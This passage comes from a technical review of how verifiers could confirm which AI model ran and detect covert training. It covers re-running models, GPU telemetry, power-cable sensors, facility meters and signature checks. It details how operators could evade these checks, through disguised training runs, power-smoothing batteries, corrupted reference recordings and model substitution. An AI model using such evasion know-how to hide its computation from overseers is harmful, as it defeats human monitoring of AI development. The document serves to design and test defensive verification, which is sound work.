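Karvonen and colleagues tested re-running on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using A100 and H200 data-centre GPUs. One change they tested was 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. It keeps the architecture the same but slightly changes most weights. From 300 tokens of output, they could distinguish the quantised models from the originals almost perfectly. A second version of the test, which compares compressed internal values instead of tokens, needed only two tokens. Re-running can therefore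 detect a small alteration throughout a model on data-centre hardware, which none of the experiments above did with emissions. The main tests did not include fine-tuning, however, and a model fine-tuned to behave differently only on rare requests might pass unless the verifier's sample included such a request.

The shared seed makes cheating much harder. Without it, the verifier can still check how likely the declared model was to write the operator's text. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the altered model's temperature, but the check based on the seed still worked.

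Checking only the internal values leaves a different loophole. An operator can generate an answer with an undeclared model, run the declared model over the finished text once, and submit the genuine internal values from that run. These values prove that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. Checking the tokens against the seed closes this loophole, because the declared model would have chosen different tokens.

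Cryptographic proofs could replace these statistical tests, but they are very slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

A verifier can check a random sample of answers, provided that the operator cannot predict which ones. As with altered chips, a sample of about 300 would probably catch a substitution that affects 1% of answers. Checking only answers generated at a temperature of zero would be simpler, because the choice of token then involves no randomness and the verifier needs no seed. But that would make the checks predictable, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that an operator could use the declared model only for requests at that setting.

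Re-running also checks only the answers the operator hands over, so it cannot rule out other work on the same machine. Even a coarse power trace could help the verifier check whether the submitted answers account for what the machine was doing.

### What a sensor gives away

A sensor that lets a verifier confirm which model ran can also help someone steal that model. The operator may not mind the verifier learning about a model the verifier already has, but the sensor would also record any other model run on that machine, and a third party might obtain the recordings. The signals also contain information about users. In the RTX 4090 experiments, the emissions depended on the input and clearly showed the number of tokens in the answer.

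One way to limit the leak is to filter out fast changes or take fewer readings. How much this hides depends on how far the verifier goes:

| Readings per second used | Sensor | What the researchers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, after averaging | Antenna 1 metre from a consumer GPU (Xiao and colleagues) | Types and settings of layers |
| About 39,000, after thinning | Coil on an H200's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | What kind of work the GPU was doing |
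| 4 million | Antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090 (Horvath and colleagues) | Partial evidence about single weights |
| 20 billion | Probe at the surface of a Jetson chip (Horvath and colleagues) | All the weights in one small layer |

The sensors measured different signals, so the table gives only a rough idea of where to set a limit. It suggests that a filter could make stealing weights much harder and still let a verifier recognise the kind of work. The architecture is harder to protect, since 10,000 readings a second were enough to recover it. One reading a second would hide the layers, because several typical runs from Xiao and colleagues' tests would fit into that interval. But it would also prevent the verifier from using the layers to identify the model.

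A software filter would not reassure a cautious operator, because the verifier might be able to switch it off. A physical filter that the operator can inspect would be better. Alternatively, a sealed device could analyse the signal and report only whether it matches the declared model. Each report would then reveal at most one bit, but both sides would have to trust the device.

Horvath and colleagues note that metal shielding would prevent anyone from picking up the leak at a distance. An operator with valuable models has a good reason to install it, and a verifier would then need a sensor inside the shielding.

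Re-running the model also threatens confidentiality, because the verifier needs the weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers. The prompts and answers are sensitive even if the weights are public. If the weights are secret, the operator would have to either hand them over, risking theft, or let the checks take place in a facility that both sides trust.

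## Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

To enforce a ban on large training runs, a verifier only needs to find out whether the chips are training a model, not which model it is. Three studies from 2026 tried to detect training with sensors at different distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used the GPU's own telemetry, and Gargiulo and Kulp used their coil on the GPU's power cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

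### The physical signature of training

The backward pass of training takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. One calculates corrections to the layer's weights, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of 1,788 fine-tuning runs. The forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one.

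Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, which needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can move the energy use of this extra computation around but cannot avoid it. However, the verifier does not know how many tokens the machine processed, and a GPU reading many users' prompts can be as busy as one in training. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 inference and forward-pass-only setups with training on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

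On a single GPU, the clearest sign of training is the drop in power use during each weight update. When many GPUs train together, the clearest sign is a simultaneous drop in their power use while they communicate, because none can start the next step until all have combined their corrections to the weights.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) presents power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) estimates that a job with 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

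Fluctuations in power from inference tend to average out across many servers because users send requests at different times, but the power can still follow a regular cycle. Wang and colleagues also recorded 405 inference runs. When they kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started and finished together, and the power rose and fell with each new batch.

### Nine on-chip readings, once a second

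Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, about half of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the telemetry into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power and how regularly the power draw repeated. A random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not.

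The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. With one check every 30 seconds, a GPU that does no training would typically trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but will then miss more training.

When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% every time. But when they trained it on just one consumer card, it was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs, so a verifier needs reference data from a range of hardware.

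The researchers then acted as an operator trying to evade detection. Over five rounds, they designed disguises to beat the current classifier and retrained it on the results, producing 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught every disguised run from families it had already seen. To estimate how it would do against new disguises, they left each family out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the omitted families averaged 92.2%, and was at least 90% for 15 of the 20. In the hardest test, which used two families designed with full knowledge of the previous classifier, the detection rate was 43% for one and 87% for the other.

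Before retraining, those two families had escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Detection therefore depends heavily on whether the verifier has already found or thought of a disguise and retrained on it, and an operator with a copy of the classifier can test new disguises in private. The classifier still caught at least 99.6% of disguises for several GPUs at once, even when they were new to it. This is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs, though the biggest machine in the study had only eight.

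A second sensor could also expose some disguises. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall. Four of the disguises kept the main processor busy, which GPU telemetry alone would not have shown, and this raised the power drawn by the rest of the computer from 68–80 watts during ordinary work to 180–230 watts.

All of these results assume that the readings are honest. If the operator owns the machine, Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs three hardware guarantees:

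- The operator cannot alter the readings on their way from the chip's sensors to the monitoring program.
- The hardware signs the readings with its own key, together with a fresh random number, so the operator cannot substitute readings from other work or replay old ones.
- The machine verifies the monitoring program when it starts, so the operator cannot replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.

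In a funding proposal on Manifund, Rahman acknowledges this weakness and plans to build a test rig with six GPUs and separate sensors for heat, sound, magnetic fields and current.

### A coil on one GPU's cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used their coil to make 930 five-second recordings of one H200 at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in training and in inference, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier, also a random forest, used 30 features of the signal's shape to sort recordings into training, inference and other work. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data, while always guessing the most common class would have been 55% accurate.

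The task was easier in some ways than it would be in a data centre. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. Choukse and colleagues report that steps in large jobs can last tens of seconds, so a verifier might need much longer recordings to capture one. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not token generation. Token generation involves heavy memory traffic, as a weight update does, so a real inference server might be harder to distinguish from training.

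The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, labelled A to D in the table. The table shows detection rates as 95% confidence ranges. It shows the loss of speed relative to ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model, as a range across four models.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected after training on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
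|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

A training run that loses 69% of its speed takes more than three times as long. An operator would have to accept that delay or use three times as many chips, and the extra chips would be hard to hide.

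The classifier summarises a whole recording, so it can miss a very short event. The added rule looks for a brief, deep dip in the current with the low frequencies typical of a weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp designed this rule after studying disguise D, so the 98% figure measures the detector's performance against a disguise its designers had studied. The 48–88% range is a better guide to its performance against a new disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp also chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their existing recordings, but it might add some on others.

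### Tracking a rhythm that drifts

Putting a coil on every GPU cable in a large data centre would be a huge job. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter for the whole facility would be enough. With a single meter, the verifier looks for the cycle of computation and communication, which repeats about once a second. This cycle appears as a narrow line in the power spectrum, which plots how strongly power varies at each frequency.

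The line is hard to detect because its frequency changes during a run. All the GPUs wait for the slowest one, so a single overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A standard test for a line at a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated training runs when the frequency was stable, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 Hz.

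Kimpson and colleagues solved this with a method from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves:

1. Divide a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the signal in 23 narrow frequency bins between about 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Calculate each bin's contrast L, the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
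4. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j, and λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which the researchers set to 1. The first sum rewards a path for staying on strong bins, and the second penalises it for jumping around.

Suppose the training line is 20 times as strong as the median bin, which gives a contrast of about 3. If the line shifts by two bins, following it adds 3 to the path's score and subtracts a penalty of 2, so the best path follows it. Noise also produces strong bins, but they are scattered, and the penalties for jumping between them cancel much of the gain.

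The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths in fewer than 20,000 comparisons. For each bin in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, and it builds on those paths in the next frame.

The verifier raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated traces from a facility running its declared inference would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the tracker detected every training run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of training runs when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, the most they tried.

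The meter can be cheap, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. When each reading averaged over a full second, the high and low phases of a one-second rhythm canceled out, and detection fell to 32%. With only one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so telemetry at Rahman and Tajdari's rate would be too slow for this method. A meter that filters out frequencies too fast for it to record properly would need about 3.4 readings a second.

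### The price of hiding from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of traces at 43 of them. Only one disguise hid training in most five-minute windows, and only in extreme forms. They studied two of these forms, which hid training in 55% and 73% of windows.

A large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier gets many chances to detect it. For each form of the disguise, the researchers simulated 200 runs of one day each and combined the evidence from successive windows. They designed the combined test to raise a false alarm on about one honest facility in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

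| | Form that hid 55% of windows | Form that hid 73% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| Detected within 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| Detected within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computation needed | 267% | 93% |

Watching for longer would not catch all of the remaining 13%, because the more effective form works best at certain rhythms and each simulated run kept much the same rhythm all day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average from one window to the next.

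Neither form slowed the GPUs down, but the model learned less from each token. The last row of the table shows how much more computation it needed to match ordinary training. An operator would choose the form that hides better, since it also needs less extra computation. That form needed 93% more than ordinary training, and adjusting the training settings reduced this to 81%. An operator with plenty of chips might accept that. The figures come from a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra computation needed for a frontier model is unknown.

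### Simulated traces and single machines

Kimpson and colleagues tested detection only on power traces generated by a computer model. The training part of that model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which takes its main parameters from published measurements. In Ko and Zhu's model, computation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during communication. Ko and Zhu could not test the model quantitatively because companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. They measured real jobs on H100 servers ten times a second, but had to use a model to estimate the power of a whole facility.

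Choukse and colleagues' readings confirm that the training cycle occurs in a real facility. The simulated inference has less support, because Ko and Zhu did not model inference and Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their own model of it against measurements. The alarm threshold depends on that model. If real inference is more regular than in the model, the tracker could flag honest operators far more than 1% of the time.

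Wang and colleagues' runs with a fixed number of requests suggest that this could happen. The risk is greatest when the cycle lasts between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, the range the tracker searches. In those runs, the cycle took about as long as the average request, so short answers would be more likely to cause false alarms than long ones. A verifier could reduce false alarms by setting the threshold from recordings of the actual facility, if it could be sure nobody was training there at the time.

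Measurements from a single GPU cannot fill this gap. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, because a lone GPU has no others to wait for. Gargiulo and Kulp used one H200 and did not test their classifier on another card. Rahman and Tajdari tested the widest range of real hardware but did not include inference for many users at once, the workload a commercial operator would most often declare.

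### Other work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm, which activities other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of activity that do not produce a trained model, including a program unrelated to AI with a similar cycle, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and an oscillation in the GPU's power controller. They tested three classifiers on these traces, all using more features of the trace than the tracker does. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from every activity as training.

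The A100's power controller oscillated at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This oscillation should matter less in a large facility because different GPUs' controllers are not synchronised. With 10,000 GPUs, the training signal would be 10,000 times as strong as with one, but the controllers' combined signal would be only about 100 times as strong. A verifier could also list each facility's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with their instruments, but an operator who learned what was on the list could exploit it.

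Permitted training also sets off alarms. If the rules allow fine-tuning or small training runs, the verifier has to work out whether a line comes from one of those or from a forbidden run. The tracker cannot measure the size of a run, and estimating it from energy use is difficult when the operator may be cheating.

The legal distinction may also become less useful. Ansari points out that developers are getting more out of extra computation during inference, and that fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. A rule that restricts only large training runs would miss some important ways of making a system more capable. Ansari also expects that training and inference may grow more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart.

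### Batteries and power smoothing

Data centres have a legitimate reason to smooth out the power swings that the tracker needs. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, but generators can take minutes to adjust. Repeated swings can also cause damaging vibrations in generator shafts. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1–20 Hz as an example of the range in which a utility might limit power swings, which includes every frequency the tracker searches. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites a reliability study that points to similar limits as a condition for connecting to the grid. A verifier therefore cannot treat a smooth power trace as suspicious.

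One way to smooth the power is to keep GPUs busy with useless work whenever their real work pauses. Nvidia's GB200 has a built-in version that stops a GPU's power from falling below a chosen level. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting this level to 90% of the GPU's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Because the smoothing happens in the GPU, moving the sensor closer would not undo it. Some signal remains, since the GPU's power can still vary between about 90% and 110% of its rating.

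Storing energy near the GPUs can also smooth their power draw. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. In a test during language model training, they cut peak demand by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a GPU's power falls by about 250 watts during communication, for 0.2 to 0.45 seconds if the cycle lasts one second. Sixty-five joules could offset a drop of that size for about a quarter of a second, so equipment NVIDIA already designed for its own racks might remove much of the signal.

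Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that uses a battery and a filter to spread a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. If the power drawn from the grid can change by at most 10% of the rack's maximum per second, their control equation implies that a once-a-second swing would be about 63 times smaller by the time it reached the grid. The tracker might still work, because its score depends on the contrast between the swing's frequency and neighbouring ones, and the equipment would weaken them all by a similar amount. It would fail once the remaining signal was weaker than the meter's noise.

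None of the three detection studies tested this kind of equipment. In the closest test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that suppressed 90–100% of the variation at a frequency near the middle of the search range, and detection fell to 45–63%. They acknowledge that a battery that flattened the load completely would erase the signal. Such a battery would not slow training or reduce what the model learns from each token, so the operator would avoid the 93% penalty and pay only for the equipment and some wasted energy.

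The verifier could put the meter between the battery and the GPUs. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training cycle. But if the batteries or capacitors are inside the racks, a single meter for the whole facility is not enough, and the verifier needs sensors in the racks too.

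## Comparing a machine with recordings of its declared work

A detector that learns from examples of training is weakest against disguises missing from those examples. A verifier can instead record the permitted work and flag whatever departs from the recordings, which requires no examples of training, disguised or not.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how this could work in a data centre. The operator runs its most common permitted jobs, such as inference with its popular models, while an inspector reads the code to confirm what is running and makes reference recordings of signals such as power draw and network traffic. After that, the inspector needs only the signals, and asks to see the code again if they drift from the reference or if the operator's usual work changes a lot.

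Kimpson calls this a signature check. A classifier trained on the verifier's own chips has to work on the operator's chips, which may run different software and models or even be of a different type. A signature check avoids this problem because its reference recordings come from the operator's own machines. It is also harder to fool, because a disguised workload has to look like one of the declared jobs, whereas it could fool a training detector just by looking unlike training.

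In return, the operator has to declare everything the machine does and then run nothing else. This is easiest for machines that repeat a few tasks all day, and researchers first tried the method on small devices.

### Small devices that repeat themselves

In October 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held an introductory meeting for a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS). The programme aimed to develop a separate monitor that could confirm what software a small device was running from its electromagnetic emissions, sound, heat or power fluctuations, according to DARPA's *LADS* page. The monitor was meant to identify which function, or even which instruction, the device was executing. Praxis Engineering received a $12.6 million contract under the programme in May 2016, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA eyes cyber security for Internet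 of Things (IoT) and embedded computing* (2016). The programme has since ended.

Clark and colleagues trained their 2013 wall-outlet monitor on recordings of both clean and infected machines, so it was only partly a signature check. In the more relevant test, they left half of the malware out of the training data. Accuracy on this unfamiliar malware was 88.5% for the drug-mixing machine and 84.9% for the industrial computer, compared with about 94% and 99.5% on familiar malware.

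These percentages make the monitor look better than it is, because most of the test samples came from infected machines. Clark and colleagues also reported the share of alarms that were correct and the share of infected samples the monitor caught. Together, these figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the clean samples from the drug mixer and about 4% of those from the industrial computer.

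Clark and colleagues thought the method suited such machines because each one runs a single application with a few tasks. They expected false alarms on an ordinary PC, which might run anything. They also assumed that the devices leave the factory without malware, so a hospital can make its recordings before any infection. A verifier of AI hardware can't assume this, since the operator may be cheating from the first day.

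### Listening to a checksum

*EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) combines reference recordings with the timed checksums that Seshadri and colleagues developed for Pioneer. It uses an antenna near the device to monitor electromagnetic emissions while the device computes the checksum, rather than only timing the reply.

The checksum is a loop, and a loop that repeats every T seconds makes the radio signal from the processor's clock grow stronger and weaker at the same rate. This adds peaks to the spectrum at

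f = f_clk ± k/T, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where f_clk is the clock frequency. On the researchers' main test device, a 16 MHz Arduino Uno, one step of the checksum takes 20 clock cycles, or 1.25 microseconds. The nearest peaks are therefore 800 kHz either side of the clock frequency. If altered code takes one more cycle per step, they move to about 762 kHz, which is easy to see. About 100 passes through the loop were enough to detect the change, more than a hundred times fewer than the best timing method needed.

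A spectrum needs about a millisecond of signal, so it can miss a brief attack just before the loop starts. For that period, the researchers compared the raw signal with a recording of an honest start. This let them catch the kind of attack that Castelluccia and colleagues had used against earlier schemes, in which malware deletes itself before the checksum and returns afterwards. An honest start took about half a millisecond, while hiding the malware took about 8 milliseconds. Like a sensor on a power cable, the antenna also helps against relays.

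The equipment was cheap, consisting of a small probe 10 centimetres above the processor and a $30 radio receiver. It detected all ten runs of each of four attacks and raised no false alarms. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because ten detections in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 74% for each attack.

Two of the researchers' difficulties would also matter in a data centre. After about an hour of continuous use, the Arduino's clock began to drift, which shifted the peaks and caused many false alarms until they measured the peaks relative to the clock. The researchers also found that one receiver could check eight devices, one at a time, but that there was too much noise with sixteen connected.

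Much of this sensitivity comes from the program, which the verifier chose and which was designed to take the same time on every pass through the loop. A GPU serving a language model does less regular work. The method also depends on a correct reference, which Sehatbakhsh and colleagues assumed the manufacturer or the user could obtain.

### Cutting a GPU program into segments

A GPU runs many threads in parallel, and their signals mix. Scheduling and competition for memory stretch or delay parts of a program, so two recordings of the same job soon stop lining up in time. The job also varies with its inputs. A single long reference recording would therefore differ in many places from a later run of the declared job.

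*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by checking a program piece by piece. GPU software consists of kernels, which are small programs that the chip runs one after another, often one or more for each layer of a neural network. Before and after each kernel, the researchers inserted a tiny function that performs an unusual memory operation. This causes a spike in one of the GPU's performance counters, which marks where to cut the recording. The markers can also encode the input's size, so the verifier can pick the right reference.

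The software then slides each segment along its own reference to find the best alignment, so delays in one kernel no longer disrupt the comparison for the next. It accepts a match if the correlation exceeds 0.8 and raises an alarm at the fourth mismatch in a row.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested this on 18 programs, using attacks on the GPU's software and memory.

| Attack | GPU | Attacks detected, average | False alarms, average |
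|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a program to the attacker's code | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Flipping bits by hammering memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

The highest false-alarm rate was 25%, for a sorting program whose kernels finished so quickly that the counters gave fewer than 20 readings for each. The researchers also designed a hardware version that takes readings faster. In a simulation of a small, older GPU, this version slowed programs by 4.6% on average.

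A verifier could use the same segmentation, but its threat model is different. Almusaddar and colleagues defended the GPU's user against an outside attacker, so they could trust the performance counters and the markers. An operator under suspicion controls the software that inserts the markers, and could use them to select whichever reference best suits the hidden work. Nvidia also switches off on-chip telemetry, including these counters, when the H100 is in confidential mode.

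### Twenty-three hours of current from one H200

Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check that used an off-chip sensor. He clamped a coil like Gargiulo and Kulp's around the power cable of one H200 GPU and recorded its current for 23.4 hours at about 200,000 readings a second. The GPU ran a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

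He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its shape, ignoring its overall strength. To learn what declared work looks like, he used an isolation forest. This algorithm splits a set of windows at random values of randomly chosen features, over and over, until each window is on its own. An odd window is soon alone, while a typical one takes many splits to separate from its neighbours. The score is

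s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the window, over 500 random trees, and c is the average number for a data set of that size. An average window scores 0.5, and the score rises towards 1 as the window gets easier to isolate.

Kimpson trained the forest on 680 windows of declared work, a little under an hour in total. Kimpson then scored 340 windows from a separate day, half of them token generation and half idle, and set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of them exceeded. A window reaches that score when the forest isolates it in about a third fewer splits than average.

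He tested five ways of disguising training: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, varying the timing of its steps, padding the steps, and lowering the GPU's power limit. The check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other disguises, although the forest was fitted without any examples of training. The check wrongly flagged 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows on a separate test day.

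Kimpson also ran the check continuously over that day, raising an alarm when three of five successive windows were suspicious. The recordings included 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, though it was already in alarm when 47 began. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

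There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came while the GPU was idle. The GPU was idle for all but 28.5 minutes, which is too little active time to show that false alarms are rare during token generation. There were none during token generation, but that would still be compatible with a true rate of six an hour. The test day included no prompt processing.

The margin between declared work and training was also thin. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and training from 0.66 to 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only at the first window of each run of token generation. One run of side-by-side training came closest to passing as declared work, with a lowest score of 0.658. An operator tuning a disguise against the detector would start from that run. Kimpson did not test a disguise tuned this way, or the one that had most reduced detection in the two earlier studies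 of single GPUs.

A labelled classifier trained on the same GPU did nearly as well and caught the same 188 episodes. The signature check's advantage is therefore that it learns without examples of training, not that it is more accurate under good conditions. Its main weakness in practice may be the amount of work an operator has to declare. A commercial operator serves many models to a varying number of users, and Kimpson found that the reference must include every kind of declared work. When he left out prompt processing, the check flagged all of it. Nobody has measured how the recording effort grows with the number of models, or tested whether the method works when many GPUs share one job.

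### How a bad reference fails

The reference has two parts, the recordings the forest learns from and the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson spoiled each in turn.

| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Only token generation in both parts | Flagged, among constant alarms | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Forest learned only token generation, but idle helped set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
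| 18 windows of training added to the 340 that set the threshold | The closest side-by-side run missed completely | Fewer windows flagged than before |
| 50 windows of training added to the 680 the forest learned from | Full fine-tuning missed completely | No rise in flagged windows |

The first fault makes the monitor useless, but it is the only one the verifier would notice. An honest inspector who forgets to record the idle machine would find out within minutes.

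Very little training is enough to raise the threshold, because the verifier sets it so that 5% of the windows score above it. If training makes up 5% of the windows and scores higher than the honest ones, the threshold ends up among the training scores. In a recording of about half an hour, that is eighteen windows, or 90 seconds of training.

When the recordings the forest learns from include training, the forest instead comes to treat training as normal. About four minutes of full fine-tuning in those recordings was enough to hide another run of full fine-tuning, but the forest still flagged every window of LoRA, a less demanding kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Hiding the side-by-side run completely took far more training, about 60% of the recordings. An operator who can corrupt only one part of the reference would therefore usually choose the threshold.

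### Making a reference worth trusting

The verifier needs recordings made while the operator cannot train, so somebody has to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the code they see is the code running. It suggests having inspectors live on site and limiting their contact with their home country, so that they can read sensitive code without passing it on.

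*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes recording the permitted work on the verifier's own hardware, where the operator cannot add anything else. The recordings would then have to match signals from a different chip of the same model. Kimpson used a single H200 throughout, so his results don't show how well this would work.

Kimpson also suggests screening the recordings with a classifier trained elsewhere. But when he rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, including its training on disguises, it labelled every window of honest prompt processing as training, so a verifier who relied on it would have rejected a good reference.

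Recording the reference on several days also helps avoid false alarms. Kimpson made a small reference from about four minutes of token generation on one day. It flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of token generation from other days. A longer reference that covered more than one day flagged less than 1%. Even recordings of idling differed from day to day.

Finally, the verifier can test the monitor by running some training as a test. The silent monitor in the second row of the table flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test would have revealed the problem. But a monitor can detect ordinary training and still miss disguised training. When the threshold recordings included 18 windows of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the side-by-side run completely. The test therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as disguised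 training would, for example by running training alongside the declared inference.

This brings back some of the guesswork the method was meant to avoid. Although the forest can be built without examples of disguised training, the verifier needs them to check whether the monitor still works.

### Warheads and templates

Arms control has a similar problem. Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that treaties between the United States and Russia count warheads indirectly, through the missiles and other vehicles that carry them. A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would require inspectors to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without learning how it works.

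The conference paper *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* compares two ways of verifying warheads. In the attribute approach, inspectors check for agreed properties, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, they measure the object's radiation and compare it with a recording from a warhead they already accept as genuine. A classifier that looks for the features of training resembles the attribute approach, and a signature check resembles the template approach. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to large numbers of identical items.

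Yan and Glaser call the authenticity of the reference warhead the "most fundamental challenge" of the template approach. One solution is to pick the reference at random from the weapons deployed on missiles, because a country that relies on those missiles for deterrence has a strong reason not to put fake warheads on them.

A verifier of AI hardware could likewise make recordings at random moments while the operator is serving real customers. This would help less than it does with warheads, because real customers give the operator a reason to run genuine inference but no reason to avoid training on the same chips. An operator who was always training a little would contaminate every recording.

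A warhead design also stays the same for years, whereas an AI company may change its models and software every few weeks. Each important change requires a new reference recording, and each time one is made there is another opportunity to corrupt it.

Secrecy is also a problem in both fields. A warhead template contains classified design information, so an information barrier would display only yes or no, like the sealed device that could analyse a GPU's signals. The host has to trust that the barrier doesn't leak information, even through a side channel of its own, and the inspector has to trust that it has no hidden switch that makes it accept a fake. Somebody also has to protect the stored template between inspections, as they would a verifier's recordings and probe.

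### What to do about an alarm

An alarm from a signature check is evidence that the machine did undeclared work, but it doesn't prove that the work was training, and a higher score doesn't make training more likely. In Kimpson's data, hidden training, open training and programs unrelated to AI all had scores in the same narrow range. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to run undeclared work.

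An agreement can still make the alarm useful by requiring operators to declare all their work. Any undeclared work then breaches that requirement, whether or not it is training, and the verifier can ask for an explanation and another look at the code.

A labelled classifier could help decide which alarms are urgent. On the test day, Kimpson's classifier raised no alarms during the non-AI programs that triggered the signature check. Training would therefore be a more likely explanation if both raised alarms than if only the signature check did. The lack of a classifier alarm would be weaker evidence against training, because the classifier could miss a disguise that was not among its labelled examples.

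## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Energy use might show a verifier how much undeclared work a machine did, which an alarm alone does not. Every operation uses some energy, so a verifier could measure the machine's total, subtract what the declared work should have needed, and treat the rest as an estimate of the undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues studied this idea in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that it works badly without other information. On an Nvidia A100, even a perfect meter might not rule out hidden work equal to the most the chip could do in that time in its declared number format.

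### One energy reading, many amounts of work

As before, the chip's power at time t is

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t)

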